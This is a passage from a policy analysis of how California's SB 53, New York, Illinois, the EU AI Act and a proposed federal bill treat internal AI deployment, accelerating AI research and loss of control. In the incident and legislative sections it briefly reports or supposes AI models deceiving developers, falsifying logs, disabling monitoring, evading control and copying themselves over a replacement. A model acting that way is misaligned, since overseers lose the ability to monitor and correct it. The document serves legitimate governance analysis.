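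These laws also rely on conditions that AI doesn't meet. Officials can list dangerous pathogens because biologists already know what they do, but nobody knows exactly what a new model can do until engineers have trained and tested it. A law therefore has to use a rough substitute for danger, such as the computing power used in training. Limiting the quantity of a chemical also limits the harm it can do. Quantity limits suit models less well because a company can copy a model at almost no cost, though limiting the computing power available to run the copies might have a more similar effect. A drug trial has a fixed plan and patients who have agreed to take part, but the people whose computers an escaped model attacks haven't consented to the risk. A reactor stays much the same for years, so its owner can wait for permission to make a major change, whereas a research team could hardly work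 if it needed permission for every day's adjustments.

Inspection and expert oversight carry over better because they do not require knowing the probability of an accident. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars who draw on nuclear regulation tend to be optimistic about adapting it to domestic AI safety. They recommend monitoring during development and testing as well as deployment, regulators with deep technical expertise, and audits by private firms. Regulators would have to compete with AI companies to hire people with that expertise.

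### The case for starting at the market

Most regulation applies only once a product goes on sale, for good reasons. A regulator can see that a company is offering a product, buy one and test it. The company knows when its duties begin, and a court can establish the date in a dispute. Supervision is also cheap, because the manufacturer usually does the assessment and officials can concentrate on the goods that look dangerous.

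Kwon and Casper concede that the alternatives are harder to run. A rule based on what an internal system does would depend on the company's own account of it. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it could catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Rules that reached too far into development could also burden legitimate research. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges that approval during development is less common than approval at later stages, and finds it mainly where a project needs a lot of capital or somebody holds a dangerous object. In the United States, for example, builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them. Frontier AI needs a lot of capital, but people still disagree about whether an unreleased model is a dangerous object.

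Most of the known harm from AI has come through products. Fraudsters, for example, mostly use models they can buy or download. This evidence is somewhat biased, because outsiders rarely see what happens inside a company. Still, the known attacks by unreleased models came only in the summer of 2026. Duties that begin at release also eventually cover most well-known models, though too late to prevent theft or sabotage during internal use.

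EU product rules on machinery, measuring instruments and civil explosives can cover things that a manufacturer makes for its own use, and the AI Act covers some systems that a provider puts into service for itself. Legislators could therefore extend product law to internal models without inventing a new kind of regulation. But a machine that a company builds for its own factory is normally finished before anyone uses it, whereas a research model keeps changing. The law would still have to specify when internal use begins and how much the model can change before the company has to assess it again.

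## Does faster AI research trigger any legal duty?

None of the enacted laws requires a company to do anything because its research has sped up. The duties they impose depend on how much computing power went into a model, how much money the company earns and whether it has released the model. A company can therefore triple its research speed without meeting any of these conditions.

### Computing power, revenue and release

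California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The threshold is more than 10^26 operations, and New York and Illinois use the same figure. California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, has "high-impact capabilities". This puts the model in the systemic-risk category, where the duties are heaviest. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, 100,000 chips would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

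Computing power works better than the other triggers for internal models because it doesn't depend on a sale. SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model. But the compute threshold reflects the size of one model, not what the company does with it or how soon the next one will arrive. The European Commission can put smaller models in the systemic-risk category after considering criteria such as their autonomy and the tools they can use, but research speed is not on the AI Act's list.

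In California, a frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Money from investors doesn't count as revenue, so a laboratory could raise $5 billion, spend it all on chips, sell nothing and never have to publish a framework. Because the test uses the previous year's figure, a company that made its first sales in 2027 and had $3 billion in revenue that year would not count as large until January 2028.

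Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model is to make it available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model does not count. The EU equivalent is placing a model on the market, which means first making it available there in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. The AI Act can also cover AI systems that a provider supplies "for own use in the Union". In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment. Even if it does, duties would begin when the company started using the system, and faster research afterwards would not trigger new ones.

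As Kwon and Casper explain, the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would apply to anyone developing a system above 10^26 operations "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", whether or not they release it. But its ban covers only giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so a company that refused to cooperate could keep using its best model for research and risk only the bill's daily fines.

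### Why research agents escape the count

The thresholds count the operations used in training, the process that changes a model's weights. Running the finished model doesn't change its weights, so the thresholds mostly don't cover how a company uses it after training.

Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. Suppose a laboratory's model uses 200 billion weights for each token, and the laboratory runs 100,000 copies as research agents, each producing 100 tokens a second around the clock. Together they perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second, or 1.3 × 10^26 in a year. That exceeds the state laws' training threshold, but none of it is added to the model's count.

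Some uses of a running model count toward the laws' compute thresholds. Reinforcement learning involves running the model to attempt tasks, and SB 53 includes that stage. The AI Act's recitals also include computing power used to generate synthetic training data. If agents spent a night writing practice problems for the next model, the computing power they used would count in the EU, but it probably would not if they spent the night looking for a better training algorithm, even though the algorithm might speed up progress far more.

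A better algorithm also makes the compute threshold less useful, because the company can build an equally capable model with fewer operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who thinks such efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

### A laboratory that sells nothing

A hypothetical laboratory in San Francisco has $3 billion from investors and no customers. It has trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, below the state threshold. Its staff use the model as a research assistant and, within a year, triple the speed of their research.

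The state laws would not apply, because the laboratory has not trained a frontier model. The federal bill would not apply either. The model is above the EU threshold, but the AI Act probably does not apply, because the laboratory has not placed the model on the European market and uses it only in California. If the laboratory opened a Paris office that used the model, lawyers could dispute whether that was "own use in the Union".

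Suppose the laboratory then put another 5 × 10^25 operations into reinforcement learning. The total would be 1.1 × 10^26, making the laboratory a frontier developer. It would have to report critical safety incidents to California, but without revenue it would not have to adopt a framework or send summaries of its internal risk assessments. The law would apply because of the extra training, and the tripling of the laboratory's research speed would still be irrelevant.

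Faster research would also let the laboratory do more without crossing the threshold. Apollo assumed that algorithms normally become about three times as efficient each year, which would become 27 times if research ran at triple speed. A year later, the laboratory could then use another 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model that would have needed 1.6 × 10^27 at the start, or sixteen times the state threshold. Even at the normal rate, the new model would be equivalent to one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations at the start, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated anyway, but acceleration makes this happen sooner.

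No known laboratory fits this description. Anthropic, the company with the best-documented acceleration, earns billions and would count as large under any of the state laws.

### A company that every law covers

A hypothetical company has $10 billion in revenue and trained its latest model with 5 × 10^26 operations. It sells models in the United States and Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Between January and July, its research speed doubles because its staff have started using a new internal model. In this simplified example, the New York and Illinois laws are already in full effect.

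| Law | Laboratory: no revenue, research speed triples | Company: $10 billion revenue, research speed doubles |
|---|---|---|
| California | No duties | No new duty; quarterly summaries and framework reviews continue on the same dates |
| New York | No duties | No new duty; much the same schedule as California |
| Illinois | No duties | No new duty; the independent audit remains annual |
| EU | Probably no duties while it uses the model only in California | No automatic duty; the company must reassess a model if it has reason to think its safety case no longer holds |
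| Federal bill | No duties | No new duty; the company must still provide materials on request |

Under the company's existing duties, each quarterly summary now covers as much progress as six months used to bring. If the company also releases models every three months instead of every six, it must publish four release reports a year instead of two. But if it keeps the extra models for its own researchers, it still publishes two.

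The EU Code comes closest to imposing a duty triggered by faster research. Pistillo cites a provision that lets companies continue to develop or use a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. A company that thought faster research had made those risks unacceptable would have to stop, but the company itself makes that judgement. Its reports to the EU's AI Office must also describe, in general terms, how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The AI Office might therefore learn that the company was automating its research without learning how much faster the research had become.

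### Where automated research does appear in the rules

The Code of Practice lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk, so signatories have to evaluate the models it covers for this ability. This duty does not cover the speed of research, which also depends on how much a company uses its models. 100,000 copies of a fairly ordinary model might speed up research more than a very able model that the company hardly uses. In a 2024 National Security Memorandum, President Biden told the Commerce Department to test whether models could automate the development of other models, but the memorandum set no limit on how fast companies could use them to do so.

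Companies' own policies go further. Pistillo collected the versions in force in 2025. OpenAI's policy covered a system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that improved the system itself. Anthropic had one threshold for a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher, and another for a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of progress. Google DeepMind had a threshold for progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and another for a model that could replace any team of its AI researchers at about the same cost.

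Anthropic made its threshold more precise in July 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. Second, the automation of research, rather than faster growth in computing power, must be a plausible cause. This is very close to the trigger that the laws lack. But Anthropic chose the figure and the baseline, and it decides whether it has met the threshold. Such a policy also has legal force only to the extent that a law like SB 53 requires the company to follow it.

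### How much faster did research become in 2026?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

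METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding was narrower because it applied to well-specified tasks, and nobody knows how closely progress on those matches progress on messier work.

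METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers cannot check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also reported that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training. However, Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research accelerating further over the next year.

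The choice of models also affects the estimate, which fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted Anthropic's scores and found that they fitted a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent internal models raised Anthropic's earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A regulator who tested only released models would therefore have missed part of the acceleration.

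AI assistance may also have contributed less to the speed-up than METR thought. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in response to METR's report that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024. AI agents were then too weak to help much with research, and the usual explanation is that OpenAI had started using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models to reason. Anthropic may have made the same gain a year later. Epoch AI, a research group, found that reasoning models improve about two to three times as fast as other models, which offers some support for this explanation. METR itself thought that factors other than AI had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But the explanation accounts better for how the speed-up began than for what is causing it now, and METR's view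 of the current cause relied on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see.

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. In November OpenAI published figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, or 7.1 times as fast. Loss is measured on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the model's perplexity (roughly, how many equally likely words it is choosing between) fell by 2 percent a year before the change and by 14 percent a year after it.

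This does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast, because the starting rate was unusually slow. OpenAI made little progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and improved its models mainly through later training. *gw's Shortform* (2026) attributes the sudden change to OpenAI fixing its pretraining problems and applying two years of ordinary human research at once. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small sample. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

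### Anthropic crosses its own line

Anthropic's public position changed within three months. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

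Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe its business to investors in a registration document called an S-1. In an amended version, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall pace and its expectations of future models, not on the performance of current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

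Anthropic's announcement that it had met the threshold triggered no duty under any of the AI laws. The company did not have to run a test, pause its research or notify a regulator. California would probably learn something from the next quarterly summary, since Anthropic could hardly describe the risks of using its models internally without mentioning that it had met the threshold. If Anthropic's published framework promised specific steps at this point, California could penalize the company under SB 53 for failing to take them.

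Securities law, which requires a company selling shares to tell buyers about important risks, applied most directly to the announcement. That probably explains why a statement about the pace of AI research appeared in a share prospectus. A laboratory with the same acceleration but no plans to sell shares to the public would not have had to file a prospectus.

### Is speed the wrong thing to regulate?

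Defenders of the present rules can reply that research speed is not itself a harm. A company might develop safety methods as quickly as more capable models, and slowing its research would delay both. But passing 10^26 operations in a training run or $500 million in revenue is not itself a harm either. Legislators use these figures as rough signs that a company needs closer attention, and research speed could serve the same purpose. It also affects how well the existing duties work, because reports should be more frequent when more can change between them.

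It is harder to answer the objection that nobody can measure research speed reliably. Even the meaning of "twice as fast" is unclear. Cotra starts with a company whose models are improving at twice the old rate and works out how much faster its researchers must be working. Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four and computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast. (Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3.)

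Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no extra computing power, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold speed-up of Anthropic's researchers. The company's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. They also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, warns that this does not mean eight times as much research, but calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output if the code is as good as before. A law that applied when research "doubled in speed" would easily cover Anthropic if it measured labour, but might not if it measured the models' improvement.

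Companies' own surveys are weak evidence too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February that relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticized the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Benchmarks barely show further progress once models score close to the maximum. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

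A company that wanted to appear slower could choose a faster period as its baseline, or use benchmarks on which its models already scored near the maximum. It could also change how it trained them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) confirms that pretraining loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

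These are good reasons not to make a company's permission to continue depend on whether its speed-up is 1.9 or 2.1, but weaker reasons not to make companies report what they measure. A report could include several measures and their uncertainties rather than a single correct figure. A company might still choose flattering measures, but if it gave a regulator the underlying data, the regulator could try other baselines, as METR did. Anthropic already had enough data in November to tell investors that it had met its threshold.

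## Does the law require action against loss of control, or only define it?

The rules mention loss of control by name, unlike research speed. The state laws include it among the incidents a developer must report, the EU's Code of Practice lists it as a risk that signatories must assess, and the federal bill would have the government test for it. Critics complain that the laws do little about the danger. Kwon and Casper write that the laws describe the risks of internal deployment "with unusual precision" but provide few ways to deal with them.

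The complaint is mostly right about the American laws. They require a large developer to have a plan and follow it, but not to reach any particular level of safety. The EU does require developers to reduce the risk, though each company has a lot of say in how much.

### What the definitions cover

SB 53 does not define loss of control. Kwon and Casper quote the act as targeting "loss of human control", but that phrase is not in the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces. The closest the act comes is its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model evading "the control of its frontier developer or user".

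A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model evading control, giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, and lawful activity by the federal government is exempt.

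The single-incident limit could matter a great deal. If a research model escaped its developer's control and stole $100 million from each of twelve companies over a year, the total would be $1.2 billion. But if each theft counted as a separate incident, none would come near the threshold. A July 2025 draft covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would probably have allowed the state to add the thefts together.

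New York's definition, in the amended text from the New York State Senate, is nearly identical to California's. The EU uses a broader term, systemic risk, which the AI Act defines as a risk from the most capable general-purpose models that could spread widely and significantly affect the European market. That effect can come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum death toll or financial loss. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which can happen before anyone gets hurt.

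The federal bill has the most detailed vocabulary. Kwon and Casper quote its references to "scheming behavior", "loss-of-control scenarios" and systems that might "exceed human oversight or operational control".

### Which incidents a developer must report

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The act recognises four kinds of incident, and legislators narrowed three of them shortly before passing it. The earlier wording is in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July.

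| Incident | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, changes them or steals them | Always counts | Counts only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Counts if it causes harm | Same, though the threshold for casualties fell from more than 100 people to more than 50 |
| Loss of control | Counts if it causes death, bodily injury or financial damage | Counts only if it causes death or bodily injury |
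| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Counts unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it | Must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

According to the committee's September analysis, the changes to the bill were meant to address opponents' concerns, and some incident categories now extended only "to those that actually result in harm". The old wording was so broad that an employee who opened a file of weights without permission would have created a reportable incident, as would a model that escaped control and cost somebody $50.

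But the new wording also leaves out serious events. If thieves stole the weights of an unreleased model, SB 53 would not require a report unless somebody was hurt as a result. If a model escaped control and destroyed $900 million worth of data without injuring anyone, the law probably wouldn't require a report either, unless the model had also deceived its developer.

The act sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but only if they already qualify as critical safety incidents. A model that is out of control and might injure someone, but has not yet done so, does not meet the loss-of-control test, because that test requires an injury to have happened.

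Deception is the only category that clearly covers near misses. Suppose the research model falsifies its activity logs to hide that it has copied some code. Even if nobody is hurt, the developer must report this if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The developer judges this first, and may well decide that the model was taking a harmless shortcut. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be very low despite apparent concealment by early versions. A company with a similar view of its own model could reasonably conclude it had nothing to report.

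The act can seem to require more reporting than it does. A press release on the California State Senate website lists "loss of model control" as a reportable incident without mentioning injury. The act's whistleblower chapter also has a second definition of an incident, which includes weight theft that damages property. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it doesn't change what their employer must report.

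New York uses the same four categories as SB 53's main definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report, counted from when they know of an incident or have good reason to believe one has occurred. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law that would make weight theft reportable whether or not anyone was hurt, but loss of control would still be reportable only if it caused death or injury. The Hugging Face breach that summer became the first big test of these definitions.

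### How a promise becomes a duty

The incident rules apply after something has gone wrong. SB 53's main preventive duty is for large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its management of risks from internal use.

Companies were already making promises of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had published safety policies, most of them after signing voluntary commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A company that broke its policy risked embarrassment and perhaps a complaint that it had misled its customers, but no AI law required it to follow the policy.

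Suppose a company's framework promises to stop using any model that evades monitoring in more than 1 percent of tests. A new research model does so in 2 percent, and staff keep using it anyway. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue the company for up to $1 million, because the law requires companies to comply with their own frameworks. The committee's summary of the July draft mentions only writing, implementing and publishing the framework, so the bill became stronger in this respect even as legislators weakened other parts.

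The company could not leave internal use out of its framework, because internal use is one of the ten topics. But the act sets no standard for how well the company must deal with it. According to the committee's September analysis, developers only have to disclose whether they deal with catastrophic risks and, if so, how. If the framework promised only to "consider appropriate measures" when a model evaded monitoring, the Attorney General would struggle to show that the company had broken it. New York's law requires a little more, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic.

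SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone much further than SB 53. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to take reasonable measures against critical harm, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order a developer to stop, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. If a model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, that would be $100 million, a hundred times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53.

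In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed a much weaker version of the shutdown rule. It would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the enacted law does not include even this requirement.

### How a company can rewrite its promise

The company in the example can also avoid a penalty by raising its limit from 1 percent to 3 percent and continuing to use the model. SB 53 requires it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. A court might hold the company to the old limit until it published the new one, though the act does not settle this.

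Publishing the change has some value, because journalists, employees and customers can object to it. Shortly before the act took effect, Anthropic wrote that under SB 53 such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", but a company can still abandon them publicly.

Two months later, Anthropic abandoned a well-known promise in just this way. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy first published in 2023, had committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The version of 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains the company's reasoning that if it paused while rivals continued, it would fall behind and less careful companies might take the lead.

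The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. An escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though people could easily think the company had bound itself. By 8 July the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

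By Anthropic's account of its documents, dropping the promise to pause did not count as changing a framework under SB 53. The company had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and had announced that the Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy". The compliance framework covers sabotage and loss of control, but this arrangement lets any company keep its ambitious promises in a voluntary document and put only what it is sure it can do in the legal one.

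Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is also part of the voluntary policy. If the company broke a promise in that policy, it would not automatically violate SB 53 unless the compliance framework contained the same promise.

The law still applies indirectly to the voluntary policy. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they appear in its framework. A large developer that claimed to be following its voluntary policy while ignoring it could therefore face a penalty, although the act protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

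A law that forbade companies from weakening their frameworks might backfire, because a company that could never withdraw a promise would have good reason to promise very little. Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change at first, but came to think it was better for Anthropic to admit its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. However, letting companies weaken their promises is a problem for SB 53, which relies on those promises for most of its safety standards.

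### When the EU requires a company to stop

The Code of Practice is the best counter-example to the critics' complaint. A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the model's systemic risks acceptable. Loss of control is one of four risks it must always assess, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. If the risk is too high, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards. The rule applies to development and use as well as sale, so it could stop work on a model that had never been released to customers, as long as the AI Act covered that model.

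But each signatory decides what counts as acceptable. Kwon and Casper quote the measure that lets companies "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" and set their own criteria for accepting a risk. One developer's framework, archived by METR (2025), accordingly contains its own "methodology for determining when risks reach unacceptable levels".

Two signatories could test similar models and find that each model disables its monitoring in 3 trials out of 100. The company that had set its limit at 5 could continue, while the one that had set it at 1 would have to stop until it fixed the problem. The same evidence would therefore put the more cautious company at a disadvantage. Kwon and Casper also worry that companies could treat their own offices as a low-risk setting and apply lighter safeguards there.

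The AI Act limits this discretion in ways that California's law does not. Companies cannot use their own criteria to decide whether the Act covers a model. The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whatever their frameworks contain. If a signatory set its limit at 50 trials out of 100 and followed its framework, the European Commission could still argue that it had failed to mitigate the risk, which California's Attorney General could not argue under SB 53.

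The Commission would need the technical expertise to show that a company's criteria were too lax. If it always accepted what companies proposed, the EU rule would work much like California's.

### How the laws compare

| Law | Where loss of control appears | What somebody must do about it | Who judges | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Definition of catastrophic risk; reportable incidents | Large developers publish and follow a framework; all frontier developers report incidents within 15 days | The developer, then a court if the Attorney General sues | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
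| New York, from 2027 | Almost identical wording | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report | The developer, then a court if the Attorney General sues | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Same template as California | Much the same, with frameworks and annual independent audits from 2028 | The developer and its auditor, then a court if the Attorney General sues | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
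| EU | The Code's list of risks that signatories must assess | Assess and mitigate the risk; signatories continue only if they judge it acceptable | The developer, using its own criteria; the Commission can disagree | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Federal bill | List of things the government would evaluate | Hand over materials and cooperate with the evaluation | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day, plus a ban on releasing the system |

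The criticism is strongest against the federal bill. Under the bill, the government would look for signs of scheming and loss of control. But as Kwon and Casper describe it, the developer's duty is to take part in the evaluation, and the ban does not cover internal use.

California's and New York's laws do more than define loss of control. They require a large developer to plan for it, and the state can penalize a developer that ignores its plan. But neither state can penalize a developer for having a bad plan if the plan covers the required topics. New York's new office can add reporting requirements, but the law does not clearly let it set safety limits. New York forbids a large developer to operate a model only if the developer has not filed its disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs.

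Illinois will be somewhat stricter once its audits begin, because an outsider will examine the company's work. California's bill also included audits, starting in 2030, until amendments in September 2025 removed them. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York also dropped audits from the final version of its law.

The criticism is mostly wrong about the EU, where the law requires companies to reduce the risk and the Code can require them to stop. A fairer criticism is that companies choose the point at which they must stop.

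### Why legislators chose transparency

California's legislators knew they were leaving out prescribed safeguards. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that regulating only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", and asked for rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing. He then appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency. The group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had known that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. Developers know the most about their own models, so the first step was to make them share what they know.

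The evidence on loss of control was thin at the time. The committee's September analysis described a test in which GPT-4 pretended to be a person with impaired vision to get a worker to solve an online puzzle for it. In another experiment, a model due for replacement copied its own code over the new version. These incidents happened in research settings, and the committee noted that experts disagreed considerably about the danger. Legislators who wanted to require a particular safeguard would have had to choose one before anyone knew which safeguards worked.

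Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* says the strategy is to start with structured transparency and build the evidence for later regulation, without freezing the technology. Transparency was also easier to pass. Business groups opposed even this version unless legislators amended it further. They complained that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without it, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. By June 2026 the company was arguing that "transparency alone is not sufficient" and that there should be some way to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models.

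Starting with transparency makes sense if the state then learns enough to write better rules. The late changes to the incident categories made that less likely. The state could learn a lot about which safeguards fail from an incident in which a model escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone, but SB 53 does not require the developer to report the incident unless the model also deceives it.

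## Do existing rules already cover internal deployment?

Existing law can apply to a model before its release, though critics of frontier AI laws can give the opposite impression. California's SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, the EU's AI Act may apply to a system that a company has never sold, and a company whose model breaks into somebody's computers is subject to ordinary criminal and civil law. Defenders of the present rules therefore ask why legislators should write new ones before anyone has properly tried these.

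### Internal use in California and New York

Three of the ten topics that SB 53 requires in a large developer's framework concern models inside the company. The developer must describe how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must also describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". New York's amended RAISE Act uses almost the same wording.

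The defenders' best evidence is that a large developer can't avoid these duties by keeping its model off the market, and must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal use.

Neither act defines "extensively", however. Suppose a company gives a new model to 1,500 of its 2,000 employees, who use it to draft emails. It also gives an unrestricted version to a team of six, who use it to run 5,000 research agents that can edit training code. If the company's framework defines extensive use as use by more than a tenth of the staff, the email version needs a review before people start using it, but the research version doesn't. A definition based on computing power or permissions would probably give the opposite result.

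Legislators had some reason not to set a numerical threshold, since a small team could easily stay under any limit on users. But without a definition, the company can choose the measure that suits it. A court might start from the ordinary meaning of "extensive", and use by six people running 5,000 agents sounds fairly extensive. But the Attorney General would have a harder case if the company had published a different definition and followed it.

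The wording also assumes a decision to use the model extensively, but staff may come to rely on it gradually. Companies can choose to set a clear starting point, as Anthropic did with its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview.

The vague word matters less than it might, because it limits only the review. The duty to assess and manage the risks of internal use has no such limit, so the framework must also cover use by the team of six. But the acts set no standard for the review, so a company that found its safeguards inadequate could still go ahead if its framework allowed it.

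### Four ways into the AI Act

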